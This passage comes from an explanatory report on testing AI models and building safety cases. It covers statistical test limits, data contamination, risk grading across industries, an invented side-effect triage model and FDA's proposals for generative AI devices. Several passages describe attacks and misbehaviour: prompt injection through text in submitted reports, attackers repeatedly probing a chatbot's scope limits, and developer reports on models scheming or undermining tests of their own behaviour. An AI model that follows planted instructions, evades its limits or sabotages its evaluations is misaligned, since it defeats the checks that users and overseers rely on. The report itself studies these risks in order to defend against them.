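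The rule can show what Drug A's rating might mean in practice. In the invented trial used earlier, 50 of 1,000 participants are at high risk. A model that misses 2% of them is as safe as one that misses 10% but is backed by a nurse who catches 80% of the misses, because each leaves one high-risk participant undetected.

To show with 95% confidence that the model misses no more than 2% of high-risk people, the sponsor would have to test it on about 150 of them without a miss, which would take records from about 3,000 participants. With the nurse, the sponsor only has to show a miss rate of no more than 10%, which takes about 30 high-risk people, or records from roughly 600 participants. Lower influence cuts the necessary test data to a fifth, but the sponsor also needs evidence that the nurse catches 80% of the model's misses, which offsets part of the reduction.

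Very low failure rates are impossible to demonstrate this way. In aviation, a common target for the most critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the same rule, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that redundancy does not solve the problem. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 cases would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent. But engineers cannot assume independence, and measuring how often the programs fail together would again take millions of trials.

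Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They calculated that if a system has run for some time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running for as long again without failing. Other evidence, such as a careful development process, can add some confidence, but they did not think it could close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

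A chatbot can answer 3 million test questions much faster than an aircraft can fly 3 billion hours. For many general-purpose systems, running enough trials may therefore be easier than meeting the conditions under which the 3/*n* rule holds.

### Why the trials must come from real use

The rule gives the failure rate only for the kinds of cases in the test. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's users ask about drug interactions and the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one in ten of those users. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If the test contains no questions about drug interactions, the chatbot could pass 3 million trials and still have that failure rate in use.

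Testers use the context of use to decide where to draw their cases from. For Drug A, they need people who meet the trial's entry criteria, with the same laboratory measurements the model will receive. For Drug B, they need images of vials from the production line, under the lighting the camera will have. The sample may still be poor, but a reviewer can compare it with the stated conditions and identify what is missing. A developer of a general-purpose system has no such description to guide sampling. Records of past conversations help, but they cover the people who used an earlier version and the tasks they had at the time.

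The trials also have to be independent. If testers write 30 questions and rephrase each one 100 times, they can count 3,000 trials, but the chatbot may get all 100 versions of a question right for the same reason. In the worst case, the test gives little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which can only support a claim that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10.

Graders must also notice the failures. If they overlook half of the dangerous answers, 3,000 apparently clean trials support a failure rate of at most 1 in 500, instead of 1 in 1,000. The result applies to real use only if the system behaves the same way there as in the test, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test or if its developer has since changed it.

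### Test data the model has not seen

A test is also misleading if the model was trained on the test data. FDA therefore wants test data to be independent of the training and tuning data, and suggests taking them from, for example, a different clinical trial or health care system. If the sponsor started from a pre-trained model, FDA also asks what data it was pre-trained on and how the sponsor obtained the model.

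A company that trains a small model on its own trial records can answer these questions, but one that builds on a commercial foundation model often cannot, because developers train such models on much of the public web and rarely publish a full list of the data. The training data may include test questions and answers that were once online, which researchers call contamination.

Several groups have tried to measure it from the outside. *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could fill in a hidden wrong answer in multiple-choice questions from a widely used test. GPT-4 reproduced the exact wording 57% of the time, and ChatGPT 52%. Guessing seems unlikely to explain so many exact matches. Some wrong answers are easy to guess, though, such as the next number in a series, so not every match shows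 that the model had seen the question.

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for passages that match the test, but this search easily misses reworded questions. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions. It scored about as well as GPT-4 on the original tests, although the usual search found no matches. They also found that between 8% and 18% of the problems in a popular programming test overlapped with public training datasets.

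The most direct way to measure the effect of contamination is to write new questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match an existing mathematics test in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little difference. Contamination therefore does not make every score worthless, but nobody can tell from the original score alone which models it has helped.

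Contamination also weakens the 3/*n* rule. If a developer knew that a model had seen 600 of 3,000 test questions, it could discard those, and the other 2,400 would support a failure rate of 1 in 800. Usually it does not know which questions the model has seen. Drug sponsors can avoid this problem by testing on records from a new, unpublished trial, which cannot have been on the web when the model was trained. A chatbot developer can likewise write new questions and keep them private, but it has to replace them if they leak or if its own staff tune the model to them.

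### How other industries scale rigour to risk

Engineers in other industries also demand more evidence when more is at stake, and some set numerical targets for each level of risk reduction. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. A company chooses the level according to how much the system has to reduce a risk. For a system that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, level 1 means that it fails dangerously less than once in 10 demands. Each further level divides this limit by ten, down to once in 10,000 at level 4. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this through testing would take about 30 trials without a dangerous failure at level 1 and about 30,000 at level 4. For software, however, the standard relies mainly on development methods and recommends more demanding ones at higher levels.

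Aircraft software has five levels under DO-178C, which the aviation standards body RTCA published in 2011, based on how severe the effects of a failure would be. Level E, for software whose failure would have no effect on safety, has no objectives. Level D has 26 objectives, level C has 62, level B has 69, and level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, has 71. At the higher levels, someone other than the developer must also check more of the work. Tests at level C must execute every statement in the program, while tests at level A must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software at any level, which fits Butler and Finelli's argument that testing could not confirm the lowest rates.

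Engineers can check such objectives against a conventional program's requirements and lines of code. A foundation model's behaviour comes mostly from billions of trained parameters, and a test that executes every line of the surrounding code reveals very little about that behaviour. Developers of general-purpose AI could borrow the practice of adding objectives and independent checking at higher levels, but they would need different objectives.

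US banks use models to set prices, judge loans and estimate losses, and their regulators have graded these models for years. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies in April, replaced guidance from 2011. Banks judge how material a model is from its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much its output matters to business decisions. They test and monitor more material models more rigorously. For an immaterial model, a bank may only need to record it and watch for changes that would make it more material.

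Unlike the medicines rating, the banking method can measure exposure as a number, such as the size of the loan portfolio, so a model that affects more money can get a higher rating. Banks also consider a model's inherent risk, which the medicines rating leaves out. This risk rises with the model's complexity and the number of assumptions behind it. The Federal Reserve advises banks to assess risk across all their models together, because several may rely on the same data or assumptions. This advice would be useful for companies whose products all run on one foundation model.

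But the banking guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which acts on its own, because both are new and changing quickly. Banks have to work out suitable controls for these systems themselves. The guidance is also weaker than its tone suggests, because a bank that does not follow it will face no supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of the law.

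| Method | What determines the level | What increases with the level | Failure rate for each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASME V&V 40 | Model influence and decision consequence | Grades of the credibility factors | No |
| FDA draft on AI for drugs | Model influence and decision consequence | Detail of the information and strictness of the acceptance criteria | No |
| IEC 61508 | Risk reduction the system must provide | Required reliability and development methods | Yes |
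| DO-178C | Severity of a failure | Number of objectives and independence of checks | No |
| US bank guidance | Inherent risk, exposure and purpose | Rigour of testing and monitoring | No |

### Does grading improve outcomes?

There is little direct evidence that grading leads to better decisions. The rib plate and heart pump studies show how to carry out an assessment, but neither followed the devices afterwards to see whether a higher grade meant fewer wrong predictions. The Federal Reserve attributes the revision of its guidance to supervisory experience, comments from banks and advances in modelling. These are reasonable grounds, but they do not show whether the earlier guidance prevented losses.

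It is hard to say how much the software levels contribute to aviation's very good safety record, because redundant hardware, pilot training and accident investigation contribute too. *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) reported no significant difference in fault rates between level A and level B code in military aircraft. That is a weak test of grading as a whole, since the two levels have nearly the same objectives. Comparing levels A and D would be more informative, but it would be difficult to do fairly because the programs at those levels do such different jobs.

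The case for grading therefore rests mostly on the plausible argument that a company should spend more of its limited time and money where an error would do more harm, and that a written scale makes it easier to see when it has not. Regulators could test part of this argument by keeping the reports from step 6 and later comparing the models' predicted error rates with their actual ones.

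## Turning a credibility assessment into a safety case

A sponsor that completes the seven steps of FDA's draft guidance has judged whether a model is good enough for one use. But the model is only part of a system that could hurt someone. People act on its output, other software passes data to it, and outsiders may try to interfere with it. In industries such as nuclear power and rail, companies use safety cases to show that a whole system is safe enough. A credibility assessment can supply much of the material for a safety case.

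### How a safety case is built

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) define a safety case as an argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular setting, and divide it into four parts. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds, including its assumptions. The objective defines "safe enough", for example as a limit on the yearly chance of a disaster. The evidence is test results and other observable facts, and the argument explains why they show the system meets the objective.

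Developers often draw the argument as a tree. The single claim at the top is that the system meets its objective. The sub-claims below it together imply the top claim, and each has its own evidence. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail, such as a test that left out an important group of users. The developer has to answer each defeater or admit the doubt that remains.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It puts more weight on timing, arguing that developers should start the safety case when they start designing the system and maintain it until they retire the system.

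Both definitions require the developer to explain why passing the tests is enough, so a list of passed tests alone is not a safety case. Buhl and colleagues presume that a system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. This approach spread after industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that fixed design rules did not encourage companies to examine the safety of their systems as a whole.

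### A model that sorts side-effect reports

Drug companies and regulators collect reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale. *Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacovigilance* (2025), by a working group of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), lists sorting these reports among the tasks for which organisations already routinely use AI. The Swedish Medical Products Agency and some companies use AI this way. Generative language models are newer to this field, and people have tried them for tasks such as summarising cases and drafting letters.

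In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a language model does the sorting. A company receives 2,000 reports a week in English, of which 100 are urgent, such as reports of a death or a suspected contaminated batch. Staff have always read reports in order of arrival, so one urgent report in five waits longer than one working day, though none waits longer than three. The company wants the model to divide the reports into an urgent queue, which staff would read within one working day, and a routine queue, which they would read within ten.

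The question of interest is which new reports a person must read within one working day. In the context of use, the model alone assigns each report to a queue, based only on the report's text. The model does not assess whether the drug caused the problem, and a person eventually reads every report.

The model's influence is high because it alone chooses the queue. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) reported that a draft of the CIOMS document uses the term "human-on-the-loop" for arrangements in which a machine decides and a person checks the result. Staff here check the model's choices when they read the routine queue, but that can be up to ten working days later, which is too late to help with the question of interest.

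The decision consequence is also high, because patients could keep using a contaminated batch while the report about it waits. The company could argue for a medium rating, since most late reports would not have changed anything. If it accepts a high rating for both, the model risk is high.

The company sets two acceptance criteria. The model must send no more than 1% of urgent reports, or one a week, to the routine queue. It must also put no more than 15% of all reports in the urgent queue, because staff can read only 300 reports from that queue a week. Without the second criterion, a model could pass by marking everything urgent. By the 3/*n* rule, the model must be tested on about 300 urgent reports without a miss to support the first criterion.

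This work may go unseen outside the company for some time. FDA notes that companies generally keep their documentation on side-effect monitoring and show it to the agency on request, such as during an inspection. They may complete all seven steps without consulting the agency first.

### From the assessment to the case

Most parts of the credibility assessment fit into the safety case, but two parts of the safety case have no direct counterpart in the assessment.

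| Credibility assessment | Safety case | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Context of use | Operating setting | Reports in English, which the model divides into two queues |
| Acceptance criteria | Sub-claims | The model misfiles no more than 1% of urgent reports |
| Credibility assessment report | Evidence | Results of the test on past reports |
| Model risk | Confidence that each sub-claim needs | High |
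| No direct counterpart | Top claim about the whole system | Few urgent reports wait too long, whatever the cause |
| No direct counterpart | Search for hazards | Outages, surges of reports, attempts to trick the model |

The company's top claim could be that, in this setting, no more than 2% of urgent reports wait longer than one working day. It divides the claim into three sub-claims:

1. The model sends no more than 1% of urgent reports to the routine queue.
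2. Staff fall behind on no more than 0.5% of urgent reports.
3. Other faults, such as an outage, delay no more than 0.5%.

The argument is that every late report has at least one of these causes, so the share of late reports cannot exceed the sum of the three limits, which is 2%. This holds even if the causes tend to occur together. The credibility assessment report is the evidence for the first sub-claim. The company can use staff rotas and records of how long reports wait as evidence for the second, and the results of a practice outage for the third. The case also rests on stated assumptions, including that new reports resemble those in the test and that the company keeps the same version of the model.

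Next, the company has to explain why 2% is safe enough. It could point out that 20% of urgent reports wait too long without the model, so the model would reduce late reports in a typical week from 20 to two. Buhl and colleagues accept comparative objectives like this, and give the example of self-driving cars, which developers often try to show are at least as safe as a human driver. But a reviewer might object that no report now waits longer than three working days, and that the model could make one wait for ten. Whether the model is an improvement depends on which worries the reviewer more, the number of late reports or one contaminated batch that goes unnoticed for two weeks. Checking the acceptance criteria alone would not have raised this question.

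Because the model risk is high, the company might require 95% confidence in the top claim. If the evidence for each sub-claim has a 5% chance of being misleading, the chance that at least one piece is misleading could be as high as 15%. To keep the total at 5%, the company could allow each sub-claim about 1.7%. The test of the model would then need about 410 urgent reports without a miss instead of 300. The company needs the extra reports because its claim now covers the whole system, which can fail in more ways than the model can.

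The calculation works less well for the third sub-claim. A practice outage shows how staff cope with an outage, but the company cannot put a percentage on the chance that it has overlooked some other fault.

### Looking for hazards

Safety engineers search for such faults systematically. Feakins and colleagues define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of that harm's probability and severity. Engineers first try to eliminate each hazard. If they can't, they make the harm less likely or less severe, and the person responsible for the system decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In the UK, that person has to reduce risk until further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

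FDA's seven steps do not include a search of this kind. The sponsor starts with a model's output and asks whether it is trustworthy enough for one decision. FDA also leaves cybersecurity out of the draft's scope, although it advises sponsors to consider it. Security matters a great deal for the sorting model, because a language model may follow instructions in the text it reads. Anyone who fills in the company's web form could add a line telling the model to treat the report as routine. The 410 past reports in the test probably contain no such instructions, so the model could pass the test and still be easy to manipulate this way.

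The company might find these defeaters and respond to them as follows:

| Defeater | Response | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A report contains an instruction to the model | A fixed rule sends every report with words such as "died" or "hospital" to the urgent queue | Urgent reports that use none of these words |
| Patients describe emergencies in slang that the test did not include | Staff read a random sample of 100 routine reports each week on the day they arrive | The sample would catch a single misfiled report only about 6% of the time |
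| A news story brings in thousands of reports in a day | The company trains reserve staff | A surge too large for the reserves |
| Staff skim the routine queue because they trust the model | Managers add made-up urgent reports and count how many staff notice | Staff may learn to spot the made-up ones |

The fixed rule would also lower the model's influence, since the model would no longer choose the queue alone. A measure the company finds through the hazard search could therefore lower the rating in the credibility assessment, as long as the rule catches reports the model would miss.

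A company cannot tell from its search for hazards when it has done enough. Buhl and colleagues expect significant disagreement about what makes a safety case adequate, and say that the field still has to agree on the "bar" a case must meet. One of their example objectives is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. A developer could not demonstrate such a low rate from experience alone, and the same is true for the most critical aircraft systems. The developer therefore has to rely on argument, and people can reasonably disagree about how convincing an argument is.

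The medicines method helps a little here, because a reviewer can use its rating to justify demanding more evidence for one sub-claim than for another. But the reviewer still has to decide how much evidence a "high" rating requires.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Work on safety cases extends to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases one of its research topics in 2024, according to Feakins and colleagues. Its researchers have since published outlines of safety cases, including one for the claim that a model cannot help with certain cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention safety cases in their policies for managing severe risks.

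Buhl and colleagues describe several arguments a developer could make. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards prevent the system from doing harm with any dangerous abilities it may have. The developer could also argue that the system reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have checked it. They expected early safety cases to rely mostly on inability, because developers already tested for dangerous abilities and had no well-established methods for the other arguments. They also expected inability arguments to stop working as models improved.

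The company with the sorting model can control it simply, with software that accepts only the words "urgent" and "routine" from the model, so the model cannot delete a report or send an email. A general-purpose system would be useless if its developer restricted its output this tightly.

Google DeepMind published an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The case concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had situational awareness, which roughly means understanding what it is and what situation it is in. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both abilities.

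In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report that six outside reviewers spent about four person-months in total on the case. They praise its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests. But DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included any incident costing more than $1 billion. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

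The reviewers' most important objection is to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike passed the ordinary checks without anyone having to hide it. It crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. A scheming model in the right position might likewise need only one bad change. The reviewers' other example is weaker. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software release, which is less than half of the reviewers' own threshold.

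They also judged that the test results gave moderate support to DeepMind's narrow claim that the model did poorly on the company's stealth tasks, but only weak support to the claim that the model lacked the stealth to cause harm in real use. A drug sponsor has the same problem when it must show that its test data apply to the context of use. DeepMind's problem was harder because it had to rule out an ability in all the ways people might use the model inside the company, and it had not described those uses in detail.

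Anthropic publishes reports that resemble safety cases, with numbered claims and sub-claims. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It used an inability claim for a narrower purpose in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, arguing that the model was unable to undermine the tests of its own behaviour. If the model could undermine them, the tests would be worth little as evidence.

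Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, meaning that a model acts on goals its developers did not intend. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and others concern how likely Anthropic is to limit the harm if a model misbehaves, so the case combines inability and control arguments. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the August report gives a worse verdict on safety than Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). This is mildly reassuring about the method, since a company that only wanted a favourable document would have had little reason to downgrade itself.

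### Criticisms and replies

Developers usually write their own safety cases, so they may notice the evidence that supports the conclusion they want and overlook the rest. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They agree that a poor one can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that only approves what a company has already decided. Their reply deals with safety cases that companies write at the last minute, but a developer that starts early may still favour evidence for the conclusion it wants.

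Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, in which outsiders try to show that the system is unsafe. The reviewers of DeepMind's case wrote three counter-cases, each a structured argument against a part of the case that the conclusion depends on. In one, they argue that no set of tests on a finished model can justify deployment if the model could cause severe harm, because reviewers would also need evidence about how the company develops and manages it. Companies do not always seek such a challenge. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's oversight trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's risk reports as still largely self-reported.

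Critics also find that developers express their confidence poorly. DeepMind listed possible defeaters of its own case but neither estimated the risk they posed nor explained why it was acceptable. Anthropic grades its claims, but in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". In the August report, it concludes that one kind of hidden, severe misalignment is "very unlikely", although none of the four sub-claims is stronger than "unlikely". Several modest pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Two of these sub-claims rest on experience with earlier models and on tests of the current ones, and both kinds of evidence would mislead Anthropic if its models were good at hiding misbehaviour. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

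Quantifying the evidence would not necessarily solve the problem. The reviewers of DeepMind's case considered calculating how strongly each test result supported the claims, but they reported their judgements in words because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two who weighed the evidence said the exercise helped them think it through, but they did not find its output directly useful. A drug sponsor has an easier task because it can count the urgent reports its model misses.

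The broadest criticism is that AI developers use the term "safety case" without adopting most of the practice. Feakins and colleagues object that developers mostly write safety cases about finished models, and argue that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft, by contrast, are safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout the design, and tests are only one step in showing this. Feakins and colleagues also criticise one published template for using test results as direct support for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument connecting the two.

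Part of this criticism applies more to the published examples than to the original proposal, because Buhl and colleagues recommend starting the safety case during development and updating it after release. AI is also harder to make safe by design than an aircraft, because an engineer knows what a thicker wing spar will do, while even the developers of frontier models do not understand in detail how the models work. Feakins and colleagues outline a better safety case, which covers development, deployment and monitoring, but no developer has yet had to defend it for a real model.

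The sorting example shows what the aircraft approach can add. The fixed rule for words such as "died" is a design choice whose effect is easy to predict, and a company that only tested the finished model might never have thought of it.

Another problem is that AI can now write a plausible safety case that nobody at the company fully understands. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever decides on deployment should have to show that they understand the case, for example by predicting what the system would do in a new situation. The proposal includes tests for this, but nobody has yet tried them on real decision-makers.

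The same paper uses the example of a hypothetical robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. The company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which it could include in its own safety case, but frontier developers do not currently offer one to customers. The drug company would have the same problem. It can test the sorting model on its own reports and restrict what the model can do, but it would have to treat much of what it believes about the foundation model as an assumption.

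## What can replace a fixed context of use

The company in the side-effect example could test its sorting model because it had first decided what the model would do. Other customers use the same kind of foundation model to correct code, draft wedding speeches and answer questions about chest pain, and the model's developer chose none of those uses. Anyone assessing the foundation model itself, or a chatbot that runs on it, has no context of use to start from.

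### What is missing

Model influence and decision consequence can't be rated until somebody names the decision. A developer could name its own decision to release the model, but a release permits every use at once. A cautious reviewer would rate the release by its most dangerous use, so every capable general-purpose model would be rated high risk, and the ratings wouldn't help anyone decide where to put more effort.

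Testers also need a population of cases to sample. A model's overall failure rate is an average over its uses, and common uses count for more:

*overall failure rate = sum over all uses of (share of use × failure rate in that use)*

Suppose a chatbot makes a serious mistake in 0.1% of proofreading tasks and in 5% of questions about drug doses. If dose questions make up 1% of its work and proofreading the rest, it makes a serious mistake in about 0.15% of tasks. If dose questions rise to 20%, the rate rises to about 1.1%, seven times as high, although the model is the same. The developer can measure the failure rate in each use it thinks of, but users determine how common each use is.

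The developer would not need to know each use's share if it required a low failure rate in every use separately. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 for each of 1,000 uses would take 3 million trials without a failure, which a chatbot developer could probably afford. Listing the uses and knowing that the list is complete is harder.

Finally, testers need a standard for a correct answer. A persuasive speech against a vaccine is a good answer for a student preparing for a debate but dangerous as advice to a parent deciding about a vaccination, so a grader needs to know the context to mark the speech.

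FDA's device centre faces the same difficulty. Digital Health Insights quotes the centre's view that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit devices that use generative AI. Regulators and developers can replace a fixed context of use in four main ways: assess each finished product, restrict what a product will do, test a sample of its skills, or start from the harms they most want to prevent.

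### Assuring each finished product

The most conservative substitute is to assess the products built on a foundation model rather than the model itself, because a product often has a context of use even when the model has none.

FDA describes this approach in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that its device centre released on 18 August 2026. The paper covers medical devices, not evidence about drugs. It is neither policy nor draft guidance, and FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to do what it describes. Formal policy could take years. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019, and the key guidance came years after the 2021 action plan.

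Under this approach, the device maker evaluates the finished device as people will use it. The law firm WSGR explains that good results for the foundation model alone would probably not be enough, because a device's performance also depends on the instructions the maker gives the model, the documents the model looks up, the safety filters and the interface. For example, one product might show the model's answer directly to a patient, while another might show it to a nurse who can correct it.

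Assessing the product restores a defined decision, population and standard, so a company can apply the medicines method with little change. It also gives the work to the company that knows the users. But assessing products separately is a poor way to find faults in the model they share.

Suppose 200 companies build products on the same model, and each tests its product on 300 cases. If the model has a fault that affects one case in 10,000, each company has a 3% chance of seeing it. The fault would appear about six times across all 60,000 tests, so the companies would almost certainly find it if they pooled their results. Without pooling, about six companies would each see one odd failure, and none would have much reason to suspect the model or warn the others.

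Product makers also know little about how the developer built the model. FDA suggests voluntary master files as a partial remedy. A foundation-model developer would send FDA confidential information about its model, and device makers could refer to that file in their own submissions with the developer's permission. A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to the drug system, where the maker of a gel capsule may not want to share its ingredients, but FDA needs to know them when it reviews a drug that uses the capsule.

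Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports what FDA would like such a file to contain:

- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data
- its known failures in health care, and its benchmark results for different groups of patients
- its safety filters and whether audit logs are available
- a commitment to tell device makers about updates

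A file with a detailed record of the training data could help with contamination, because FDA could check whether the model had seen the test data. But the file would not authorise the model for any use, and Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness themselves.

FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose this information. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies prepare submissions to FDA, thinks some developers might publish it to attract device makers as customers. That seems possible, but medical devices are probably a small part of a large developer's business, while a capsule maker depends on drug companies. A device maker might also be allowed to refer to the file but not to read it, in which case its safety case would still rest on assumptions about the model.

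The approach helps least when the finished product is itself general-purpose. A consumer chatbot has instructions, filters and an interface, but its users still decide what to use it for. It may also fall outside device law. Covington criticises FDA for not explaining which generative AI functions count as devices. FDA has asked an advisory committee how to monitor devices that send queries to consumer AI services, which are not themselves devices. Most of such a device's processing could therefore happen in a service that no device maker controls.

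### Enforcing a scope

A developer that can't predict what users will ask can restrict what the product will do. The developer writes down the permitted tasks, builds the limits into the product and tests whether they hold. These limits can then partly replace a fixed context of use, because users can't simply ignore limits that the product enforces.

Some limits are very strong, like the software that let the sorting model answer only "urgent" or "routine". Innolitics describes a similar design in an UpDoc device that FDA cleared in December 2025. A language model handles the conversation, with a fixed protocol behind it and a clinician supervising. But MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Both could be right, because a company can have clearance for a device it does not yet sell.

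Most chatbots have weaker limits. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, or uses a second model to screen them. These limits usually hold, but the developer has to measure how often they fail. FDA's paper includes tests for this, in which testers would try to manipulate the device emotionally, hide instructions in the text it reads, and steer long conversations away from the permitted subject. They would also count refusals of legitimate requests as failures.

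Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, 2% of them out of scope, and its limits stop 99.9% of those. About 20 would get through each day, which may be acceptable if those failures are random. But an attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 63%. Attackers also learn from each refusal, so a test on ordinary requests overstates how well the limits work against them.

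Restricting an AI system to one subject barely narrows the range of possible inputs. An app that advises only on rashes will still receive countless descriptions of them, some vague or wrong. Occasionally a rash is a sign of meningitis. The app then has to identify the case as outside its scope and send the user to hospital, which requires medical knowledge beyond rashes. Testers therefore have to cover cases just outside the scope as well as those within it.

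The main drawback of restricting an assistant to uses the company can list is that the assistant is no longer general-purpose. Restrictions also do little to limit models that developers publish for download, because anyone with a copy can retrain the model to ignore them.

### Sampling competence

Examiners test a sample of a doctor's knowledge and skills because they cannot test the doctor on every future patient. New doctors then work under supervision. FDA describes competency assessment, the central idea of its discussion paper, as inspired "at a high level" by how medicine trains and evaluates physicians.

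According to Innolitics, FDA draws on three academic proposals: a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (*JAMA*, 2026), and proposals by Patel and Blumenthal (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2026) and by Freyer and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the parts of medicine on which FDA models its approach: training, licensure, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

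Before a device goes on sale, its maker would benchmark it outside the clinic by running the configured device through large numbers of standard tests, then confirm the results in clinical conditions. The device's intended use and risk would determine which of FDA's ten proposed elements apply. FDA places devices on a grid by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do.

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
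|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | How soon the device urges urgent care as a case develops, and whether it does so too often |
| Safety | Staying in scope | Resistance to manipulation and drift, without needless refusals |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, patients with special needs |
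| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, and no hasty diagnosis |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clear language, empathy, and no pressure on users or encouragement to trust it blindly |
| Generalisability | Robustness | The same quality in repeated runs, with reworded questions and in long conversations |
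| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Results for different demographics, dialects, accents and levels of literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Agentic skills | Safe planning, noticing tool errors, checking with a person before irreversible steps |

The last element would apply only to agentic devices, which plan and carry out tasks on their own.

An app might, for example, answer questions from people with high blood pressure. To test how it recognises emergencies, a tester could complain of a headache, mention six messages later that one arm has gone numb, and count the messages until the app tells the user to call an ambulance. To test robustness, the tester could repeat the conversation 20 times in different words. Real users may never have exactly this conversation, but the tester assumes that an app that handles it well will also handle others that need the same skill.

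FDA would want device makers to set their methods and acceptance criteria before testing. Graders would use scoring rules that follow clinical guidelines or that experts have validated. All graders, including language models, would be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the foundation model. FDA also warns that public benchmarks may have leaked into training data, may have become too easy, or may not represent real patients.

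Because benchmarks can miss problems that arise in real use, FDA lists five forms of clinical confirmation, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the device maker runs the device on inputs from past patients, and can add artificial cases where data are scarce.
2. In a shadow deployment, the device runs alongside normal care, but its outputs don't reach the people giving that care.
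3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients and use the device.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
5. In a prospective study, researchers follow new patients, sometimes in a randomised trial.

FDA might not require a prospective study for every device, but the easier methods have a weakness when the device is a chatbot, because what a user writes next depends on the chatbot's last reply. A recorded conversation can't show how a patient would have responded to a different answer, and in a shadow deployment patients never see the replies. Actors can respond to the chatbot, so they are more useful here than their place in the middle of the list suggests.

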